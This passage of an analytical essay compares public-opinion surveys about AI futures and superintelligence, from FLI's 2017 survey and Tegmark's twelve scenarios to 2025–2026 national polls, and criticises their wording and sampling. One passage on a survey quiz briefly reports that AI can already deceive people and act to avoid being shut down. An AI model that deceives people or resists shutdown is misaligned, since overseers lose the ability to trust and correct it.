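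The excerpt also gives two reasons the project might not have been worth doing. The far future may be so unfamiliar that people's present preferences don't apply to the options that eventually arise. Those preferences may also rest on intuitions that suit life today but would be a poor guide to a radically different world. The applicant later wrote that they had been "grasping at straws" for a topic that would use their psychology degree, and they dropped the project.

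### FLI asks its own conference

FLI itself came closest to repeating the survey, at a conference on AGI in Puerto Rico in January 2019. *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) lists a session on the first morning in which participants were asked which "destinations" they preferred. That afternoon, a speaker summarised the discussions and polls about long-term goals, and FLI held panels on the questions that had divided participants most.

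The five questions were whether to build superintelligence, what should happen to humans, who or what should be in control, whether AGI should be conscious, and what goal civilisation should strive for. Four closely match questions in the 2017 survey. The fifth, about humans, is the one from *Life 3.0* that FLI left out in 2017. No panel covered the spread of life into space, perhaps because participants disagreed less about it or because FLI didn't ask.

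Gronlund gives no percentages. FLI posted videos and slides only when speakers agreed, and it posted neither for the talk that summarised the polls. Groups had brainstormed about destinations at a workshop two days before the conference's main sessions opened, so participants may have been choosing among futures they had written themselves rather than Tegmark's twelve.

The programme still gives some idea of where participants disagreed. They were AI researchers and specialists in economics, law, policy, ethics and philosophy, and many had thought about these questions for years. If they disagreed about whether to build superintelligence, explaining the issue better to the public may not produce agreement. But "greatest disagreements" is relative, so a question could have been among the five most divisive even if 80% of participants gave the same answer.

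### Two surveys that were mostly about something else

David Wood, a futurist, ran Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI* as a Delphi survey, in which people answer, read one another's answers and comments, and can then change their minds. He said he wasn't trying to measure the opinions of the public or even of experts. A second round, *Anticipating AI-30*, opened on 1 September 2023 and covered the AI systems that might exist by 2030. Wood hoped to pass its conclusions to participants in the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park that November.

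Letting people see other answers first was a weakness of FLI's survey, but it is central to a Delphi survey because the organiser wants to find out what people think after hearing the arguments. But Wood changed the questions between the two rounds, so comparing the rounds couldn't show whether the discussion had brought people closer to agreement.

The table sorts the opening questions of both surveys by what respondents had to supply.

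| Round | Question | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Is Wood's minimal definition of AGI a good starting point? | Definition |
| First | By what date will there be a 50% chance that AGI exists? | Forecast |
| First | How likely is an incident involving AI that kills at least a billion people within ten years of AGI's creation? | Forecast |
| First | Which economic effects should planners worry about most? | Partly a forecast, partly a preference |
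| Second | How will AI in 2030 compare with AI in 2023? | Forecast |
| Second | How significant are the unexpected abilities that emerge in large AI models, and what do they imply for governance? | Mostly a judgement of fact, with a pause as one option |
| Second | When would a highly intelligent, independent AI help humanity flourish? | Prediction about AI |
| Second | How could countries agree on which uses of AI are too risky? | Proposals |
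| Second | Is it desirable and possible to monitor all advanced AI? | Partly a preference, partly a judgement of feasibility |

None of these questions asks people to choose between complete futures, and the few options that express preferences are listed alongside predictions and other opinions. In the question about emergence, one option is that the idea is overhyped, another is that surprising new abilities will appear, and a third is that there should be a pause until people understand them better. Someone who expects surprises and also wants a pause agrees with two options, and if they choose the prediction, their preference for a pause isn't recorded.

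The question about monitoring has a similar problem. A respondent who answers "no" might object to worldwide surveillance or might think it wouldn't work. Iain Beveridge, one of the participants, gave the second reason, pointing out that people can run AI models in a garage without an internet connection. In his notes on the question, Wood added that the monitoring system mustn't let an autocrat dominate the world. Tegmark's 1984 scenario has no such safeguard, so a person could support Wood's version and reject Tegmark's.

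For these questions, Transpolitica lists any answer options and quotes selected comments, but gives no totals. Wood chose the comments for their quality, and anyone who thought they had something useful to add could take part. A view supported by five quoted comments therefore wasn't necessarily more popular than a view supported by one.

In the comments, people gave their reasons, which FLI's charts don't show. A participant named Neil thought that halting AI would make a catastrophe more likely. He argued that if researchers keep developing it in the open, they find the dangers while the systems are still weak, whereas after a halt it would arrive at full power without the safety work that should have come first. Tony Czarnecki wanted most democratic countries to create a single centre to develop one superintelligence, because nobody could monitor dozens of them. As in the gatekeeper scenario,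 there would be only one superintelligence, but governments would be responsible for preventing rivals.

Participants also disagreed about what AGI means. One wanted it to mean an AI with all the cognitive abilities of an adult human, and Czarnecki wanted it to mean one that can solve any task better than any human. Two people using those definitions could give dates for AGI that are decades apart while expecting the same events. The same confusion could affect a vote on whether to build it.

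### Choosing the likeliest future

Other exercises have described futures to volunteers but asked how likely each one was, not which they preferred. Hanson, an economist, ran polls on how many descendants humanity will have. In *Three Futures*, he finds that about half the responses fit a future in which humanity ends after only about ten times as many people have lived as have lived so far. About a quarter fit a much larger but still limited population.

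In *Scenario Mapping*, an online exercise about how advanced AI might develop, volunteers rank the elements of possible scenarios by plausibility and impact on society. The organisers planned to use the rankings in a morphological analysis, a method that lists the main dimensions of a problem, gives each several possible states and examines how the states fit together. The results could help researchers exclude combinations that make no sense before running a conjoint experiment.

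### The twelve names return

Tegmark's scenarios circulated again in 2026, although there is no sign that anyone asked the public to vote on them. On 20 May, The Blaze's *MIT's AI future scenarios range from 'Star Trek' utopia to human extinction* (2026) credited the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with identifying the twelve futures, which in fact came from Tegmark's book. BlazeTV host Pat Gray read out descriptions of them and enjoyed some but found others unsettling.

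In *MIT Professor*, a post on the discussion board of the investment website The Motley Fool, intercst shared a similar list for users who didn't want to watch a 35-minute video. Like Tegmark's list, it has twelve entries, but it omits reversion, and its last entry is a reminder that people still have a choice to make, not a future. In its protector god scenario, humans control their own lives, whereas in Conn's summary they only *feel* in control. A poll using this list would therefore reveal little about whether people mind being deceived by a kindly AI.

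Another user complained that the list left out what they saw as the most likely outcome, in which AI becomes a valuable tool but never a superintelligence, and many competing AIs keep one another in check. That reply got eleven likes, compared with five for the list. The user was making a forecast rather than stating a preference, and forum likes are weak evidence of public opinion, but the complaint also points to a gap in the 2017 survey. Someone who wanted useful AI without superintelligence had no obvious scenario to choose, since the egalitarian utopia abolishes property and 1984 is a surveillance state.

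### Stop, delay or carry on

In September 2025, the science news website Live Science asked its readers whether humanity should let AI reach the "singularity", the point at which it surpasses human intelligence and could improve itself beyond human control. The site's article *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports the answers of the first 1,787 readers to respond.

| Answer | Share | Type of answer |
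|---|---|---|
| Stop AI development now because the risks are too great | 46% | Preference |
| Delay it until there are proper safeguards | 30% | Preference, with a condition |
| The benefits will outweigh the risks | 9% | Judgement |
| It doesn't matter, because we will never reach the singularity | 5% | Forecast |

The article doesn't account for the remaining 10%. Of the readers who answered, 76% wanted to stop or delay AI, but the poll offered no end states, so nobody knows what sort of world they hoped to reach. Those who voted to stop could have wanted the egalitarian utopia, a return to simpler technology, or life as it was in 2025, while those who voted for delay could have wanted almost any of Tegmark's futures, provided that somebody made it safe first.

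Some of the answers also overlap. A reader who thinks superintelligence is impossible may still want to stop AI because of the harm it does today, and would have had to choose between the first answer and the last. "Stop AI development" could mean stopping all work on AI or only the work that leads towards superintelligence.

The poll's introduction was alarming. Afifi-Sabet, in *Do you think we should stop the progress of AI*, mentioned the prospect of new scientific discoveries, but then asked whether people should stop AI before it could "snuff us out at the snap of its fingers". A calmer question would probably have attracted fewer votes for stopping, although it is impossible to say how many fewer. The respondents were also volunteers, which limits how far the results can be generalized.

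According to Live Science's headline, readers believe it is too late to stop AI. The headline is based on the comments, where most people took this view, not on the votes. The two results are compatible. One commenter wrote that it was too late and that she was glad to be old. She could have voted to stop AI to express regret, or skipped the poll because she thought the question was pointless.

### What 80,508 Claude users hoped for

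Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude, let people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list. Over one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with an account on its website to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears. In March 2026, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* presented answers from 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. The interviewer, a version of Claude, asked set questions and chose follow-ups based on the replies. Claude then sorted each person's main hope into one of nine categories, which Anthropic described as falling into broader groups. The table adds up the shares in each group.

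| What people mainly wanted | Anthropic's categories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| More room for life | Life management 13.5%, free time 11.1%, financial independence 9.7% | 34.3% |
| Better work | Professional excellence 18.8%, entrepreneurship 8.7% | 27.5% |
| Personal growth | Personal transformation 13.7%, learning 8.4% | 22.1% |
| To create something or improve the world | Societal transformation 9.4%, creative expression 5.6% | 15.0% |

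About 1% of respondents didn't describe a hope. Only 9.4%, around 7,600 people, were in the societal transformation category, meaning they mainly wanted AI to help solve problems such as disease, poverty or climate change. The others may still have cared what kind of society they lived in, but Anthropic had asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The last two words prompt people to talk about their own lives. If the question had ended with "for the world", many of them might have described a society.

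The hopes were also much closer to being realized than Tegmark's futures, such as the protector god. When the interviewer asked respondents whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they wanted, 81% said yes.

Follow-up questions changed some of the answers. Many people first mentioned getting more work done, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they talked about their families or their free time. Someone who first wanted AI to handle their emails, for example, turned out to want more time at home. The drawback is that each person's category depends partly on how far the interviewer pressed them and on how Claude interpreted the conversation.

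When asked how AI might develop in ways that went against their hopes or values, respondents raised an average of 2.3 worries. The most common was unreliability, at 26.7%. Another 21.9% worried about losing human autonomy, for example if AI makes decisions without oversight, and 13.1% worried about surveillance and privacy. These concerns are relevant to the benevolent dictator and 1984 scenarios, but most people were probably thinking of something nearer than a world government. Only 6.7% raised existential risk, which included uncontrollable superintelligence and human extinction, fewer than the 11.7% who complained that AI was too restricted.

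Open questions measure what comes to mind, which isn't the same as what people believe when asked directly. In Anthropic's figures, the share who worried about unreliability rises from 26.7% to 37% when Claude counts people who discussed it as an obstacle to good decisions anywhere in the interview. Similarly, 6.7% brought up existential risk, but others would probably have called it a serious danger if the interviewer had mentioned it.

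Hopes and fears often went together. People who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to worry about becoming dependent on it, and all five pairs of benefits and harms that Anthropic studied were linked in this way. Tegmark's friends had similarly mixed feelings about his scenarios, but a vote for a single scenario doesn't record the voter's worries about it.

Anthropic acknowledges that its respondents were active users who already found Claude useful, and that asking about hopes first may have made them more positive. They were also talking to the company's own product, which may have made some of them more polite. Live Science, by contrast, gave its readers a reason to be afraid and then offered "stop" as an answer. The results therefore don't contradict each other, even though 46% of Live Science's respondents wanted to stop AI and only 6.7% of Anthropic's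 mentioned existential risk. To find out how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from the people, someone would have to split one sample at random and put one question to each half.

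## Do surveys of representative samples agree with the volunteers?

The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for FLI between 29 September and 5 October 2025, eight years after FLI opened its first survey to anyone who found the page. FLI wanted the new answers to represent the whole country, but it mainly asked how people should develop advanced AI, if at all, and didn't offer the twelve futures.

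### Who answered, and what they read first

For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette says it reached people by text message and through a survey panel, and weighted their online answers to match the national population. The firm also says it selected everyone at random. That could mean texting random phone numbers, which gives almost every adult with a mobile phone a chance of selection, though most people ignore such messages. It could also mean picking random members of a panel, which gives a chance only to people who have joined it, and many online panels consist of volunteers. The firm doesn't give a response rate, the number of people from each source or the characteristics it used for weighting, so it is safer to call this a representative sample than a probability sample.

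The stated margin of error of 2.2 percentage points matches the formula for a simple random sample (1.96 × 0.5/√2,000), which does not account for weighting. If uneven weights had reduced the effective sample size to 1,300, for example, the margin would be 2.7 points. Neither figure accounts for bias in who chose to answer.

Respondents read definitions of expert-level and superhuman AI. Expert-level AI can work towards complicated goals on its own and match skilled professionals in many kinds of work, such as running a whole research project, treating patients or managing a company's strategy for years. Superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", for example by outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing even better AI. This second definition is close to what FLI meant by superintelligence in 2017. Respondents also read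 that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and that supporters promise enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

They then rated six benefits of superhuman AI as reasons to develop it, and six risks as reasons not to. If the questionnaire followed the order of the published report, the risks came second and were fresher in people's minds when they gave their overall view. Some people also seem to have struggled with the questions. While 66% rated human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, 23% rated it a bad reason. Some of the 23% may have thought extinction too far-fetched to count. Others may have been confused by a scale on which "good" meant a good reason *not* to do something.

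### What the 2,000 adults wanted

The main question was how each kind of AI should be developed. The table combines Bryson Gillette's figures with those in FLI's summary. Figures marked "about" come from subtraction and could be off by a point because of rounding.

| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | About 34% |
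| Answers that Bryson Gillette calls "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 12% | About 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| The rest, apparently unsure | About 4% | About 4% |

The first two rows for superhuman AI add up to the 64% that FLI put in its headlines, but they combine two different views. Someone in the second row might welcome superhuman AI next year if scientists agreed that it was safe, while someone in the first would still oppose it. The second row is also mixed, because a respondent who thinks nobody could ever prove such a system safe might choose it and effectively mean "never".

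Bryson Gillette's executive summary states that just under one in ten adults are "bought in" to expert-level AI, meaning they chose normal business processes or maximum speed. In the firm's tables, this group is 17% of adults. The tables are more detailed and agree with one another, so the summary's figure is probably wrong.

In a separate set of questions, respondents rated how strongly they supported various approaches to AI, and they could support more than one. The Future of Life Institute reported 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development and 64% for an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe, so at least 37% must have supported both. The two positions can be compatible, since a government could order a pause and then regulate whatever followed, but neither percentage shows which approach people would pick if they could have only one. The 64% for a pause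 is also a different result from the 64% in the table, and the two are easy to confuse.

Although 64% of respondents would forbid superhuman AI or delay it until it is proven safe, 67% thought that someone would develop it, and 49% thought this would happen within five years.

### Do 95% of Americans oppose a race to superintelligence?

FLI released the poll alongside a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Tegmark as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

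Tegmark evidently got 95% by subtracting the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible" from 100%. The margin of sampling error on that 5% is only about one point. But the other 95% includes about 4% who were apparently unsure, 16% whose answers Bryson Gillette calls ambiguous, and about 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes. FLI describes the 5% as supporters of the "status quo" of fast, unregulated development, but the 11% may well be content with what companies are doing now too, since several large companies competing to build superhuman AI is arguably normal business. On that reading, the 5% and the 11% both accept the race, for a total of 16%.

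One American in twenty wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and 64% wanted it delayed or forbidden. Only the answers chosen by that 64% would clearly rule out a race, so we can't assume that everyone who didn't choose the fastest option doesn't want a race.

Support for speed is higher when the question is worded differently. Adults who did badly on Bryson Gillette's quiz about what AI can already do were 15% of the sample, and 39% of them supported "unrestricted development" when the firm asked about it as a separate approach. Those supporters alone are about 6% of all adults, so total support for that approach must have been higher than 5%. In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which two in ten registered voters preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten preferred a careful approach.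 The Fox question was about AI in general and offered only two answers, one of which included a reason to hurry. Respondents may also find a race against China more appealing than a race between companies.

The 5% is more believable as a measure of how few people want AI to speed up. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that only 8% of people in a later national poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC thought AI was developing too slowly. But 27% thought the pace was about right, and Tegmark's phrasing doesn't account for them.

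### The 2017 and 2025 questions compared

| Subject in 2017 | Closest question in 2025 | Are they comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, and whether this will be good | When expert-level and superhuman AI will arrive | Loosely, and only on timing |
| Whether respondents want superintelligence | How superhuman AI should be developed, if at all | Loosely, because only the 2025 answers include conditions |
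| Who should be in control if superintelligence arrives | Who should decide whether and how to develop it | No, since the people who approve a system need not control it afterwards |
| Whether an AI helper should be conscious | None | No |
| What a future civilisation should strive for | Which benefits are good reasons to develop AI | No |
| Whether life should spread into the cosmos | Whether space exploration and colonisation are a good reason to develop superhuman AI (56% said yes) | No, since people can want one without the other |
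| Which of the twelve futures respondents prefer | None | No |

The most tempting comparison, in the second row, depends heavily on how the question was worded. If FLI had asked its 2025 respondents the 2017 question, which had no conditions, the 16% who were bought in would presumably have said yes and the 30% who wanted superhuman AI never to exist would have said no. Everyone else could have given either answer. Someone who wants superintelligence once it is safe could say "yes" because they want it, or "no" because it isn't safe yet. The same 2,000 people could therefore have produced a "yes" share anywhere from 16% to 70% without changing their opinions.

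Even a reader who copied the 2017 percentages from FLI's charts couldn't treat the difference between the 2017 and 2025 results as a change in opinion. The 2017 volunteers could have come from any country, chose to take part and could look at earlier answers before giving their own. The 2025 respondents were all U.S. adults. They had read about benefits and risks, and they answered almost three years after ChatGPT was released.

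AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024) includes a 2018 poll that is closer in time to the volunteers' answers. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, asked 2,000 Americans about developing "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as machines that beat the median person at almost every economically relevant task. Of those surveyed, 31% supported developing it, 27% opposed it, and 42% were in the middle or unsure. That is a much lower bar than superintelligence, so the result doesn't show what Americans thought of superintelligence in 2017, but it suggests that much of the public had no firm view. FLI's volunteers probably had stronger opinions, because people without strong opinions rarely look for a survey to take.

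It is harder to tell which way the volunteers would have leaned. In 2025, 16% of adults were bought in to superhuman AI, and 66% of those adults were men. If half of all adults are men, about 21% of men and 11% of women were bought in. In a sample that was 80% male but otherwise typical, the overall share would rise only to about 19%, so sex alone would make little difference. Interest in AI probably matters more.

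Bryson Gillette measured familiarity with AI through a quiz and through self-ratings, and the two gave opposite results. Among adults with high quiz scores, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But people who rated themselves advanced or expert were overrepresented in the bought-in group, making up 36% of it. The quiz may also exaggerate the link between knowledge and caution. Respondents scored points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who believes those things has a reason to be cautious. So even if FLI's volunteers followed AI closely, that would not show whether they were keener on superintelligence than other people or more afraid of it.

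Live Science's poll of volunteers allows a closer comparison, because it took place only weeks before FLI's representative survey. Majorities of both groups wanted restraint. The volunteers seemed to favor more drastic action, which is unsurprising given the poll's alarming introduction. Among them, 46% wanted to stop AI now, while 30% of FLI's sample wanted superhuman AI never to be developed. But stopping AI is different from never developing superhuman AI, so the two surveys agree only roughly at best.

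### Whether people want a ban depends on the alternatives

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked about banning smarter-than-human AI in 2023 as part of its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The survey is nationally representative, and the institute registers its predictions before collecting answers. It ran one wave in 2021 and two in 2023, with 3,500 responses in total. FLI wrote that, to its knowledge, its 2025 poll was the first large public survey to deal specifically with American attitudes to developing AGI and superintelligence, but the 2023 question makes that claim doubtful.

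*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 63% of respondents supported a ban on developing AGI smarter than humans. This is about twice the 30% who told FLI in 2025 that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, but almost the same as the 64% in the same FLI survey who chose either "never" or "not until it is safe". Most likely, many people who support a ban would accept one that ends when the technology is safe, but the AIMS survey didn't offer that as a separate answer.

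People also tend to agree with statements in surveys. In the institute's survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development when asked about supporting it, and 37% opposed it when asked about opposing it. Nobody can sensibly do both, yet the figures add up to 108%, so at least 8 points came from the wording if the groups who answered each version were alike. If wording affected the question about a ban equally, the 63% could have been nearer 55%, which is still a majority.

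AIMS also covers parts of Tegmark's scenarios that FLI left out in 2025. In the 2023 survey, 70% supported a global ban on developing sentience in AIs. This is the closest result from a representative sample to FLI's question about conscious helpers, although a person could want an unconscious helper without wanting to outlaw conscious ones. The survey also found that 71% supported a global ban on AI-enhanced humans and 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers. Both the libertarian and the egalitarian utopia include cyborgs and uploads, so many Americans may object to these scenarios regardless of their property rules.

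### Polls from 2026

Most national polls on AI in 2026 were about its pace, its risks or its regulation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* covers YouGov's poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, which had a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most respondents wanted AI development to slow down, and very few wanted it to stop completely. At the end of that month, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The same firm did the polling that found 64% in 2025, but the difference doesn't show a fall in opposition, because the question changed and the 2026 poll sampled registered voters rather than all adults.

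One poll did make people choose, but between policies rather than futures. In June, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices. According to the institute's report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative, including a ban, and having no regulation always lost. This makes mandatory standards the Condorcet winner among the policies on offer. The same kind of contest between Tegmark's futures would show whether one of them beats all the others.

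The newest poll to describe AI futures comes from Blue Rose Research. Teslo (2026) published the main results on 28 November in *Building an unpopular world*. The firm asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies present as success. The last column of the table matches the poll's questions to Tegmark's scenarios, which Blue Rose didn't mention.

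| What Blue Rose asked about | Result | Scenarios it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| A world without work | 65% opposed, 20% in favour, 15% unsure | Egalitarian utopia, where robots do nearly all the work |
| Humans making all major decisions | 68% in favour | Enslaved god, and the futures without superintelligence in which humans survive |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% opposed | Benevolent dictator and zookeeper, and perhaps protector god |
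| Legal rights for AI | 72% opposed | Libertarian utopia, where AIs own property |
| Having no superintelligent AI agents at all | 45% in favour | Egalitarian utopia, 1984 and reversion |

At least 14% of respondents (59% − 45%) opposed living under superintelligent AI but didn't ask for a world without it. Some of them may want a superintelligence that works for humans and doesn't govern them, as in the enslaved god scenario. Others may have been unsure about the last question.

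Teslo concludes that Americans reject even the hopeful visions of AI. The poll results support this for the features Blue Rose asked about, but "a world without work" leaves out how people would support themselves, and some respondents probably pictured poverty. In an earlier Blue Rose poll, 12,000 Americans imagined a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work and said what they would want in it. Ramamurti concludes in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that they wanted the gains shared broadly and equally. People could oppose such a world and still have a clear idea of what would make it bearable.

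Blue Rose also found that 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing. This seems to conflict with the CBS poll because Blue Rose only let people choose whether to push the button, while CBS also let them choose a slowdown. The AIMS and FLI results differ in much the same way.

*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticised Blue Rose's March survey for leading with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and burying an almost even split between optimists and pessimists about AI's future. It also objected that the firm had tested a political advert with the baseless claim that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. These are good reasons to check how Blue Rose worded its questions before relying on its headline results, but they don't show that its sample was unsound. ITIF also dismissed superintelligence as a science-fiction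 hypothetical, an objection that would rule out every survey of this kind.

A search of polls published up to the end of November 2026 found no representative survey that offered Tegmark's twelve scenarios or a close equivalent. Blue Rose came nearest, but as Teslo reports the results, respondents judged each future separately, so the results don't show which one they liked best. Of the twelve futures, 1984 and reversion best fit the majority views on work, human decisions and rule by AI, because people in both would still have jobs and no AI would govern them. But few Americans would be likely to choose the surveillance state of 1984 or reversion's end of modern technology if they saw the whole list. It is also arithmetically possible that no respondent held all three majority views, since 65%, 68% and 59% add up to less than 200%.
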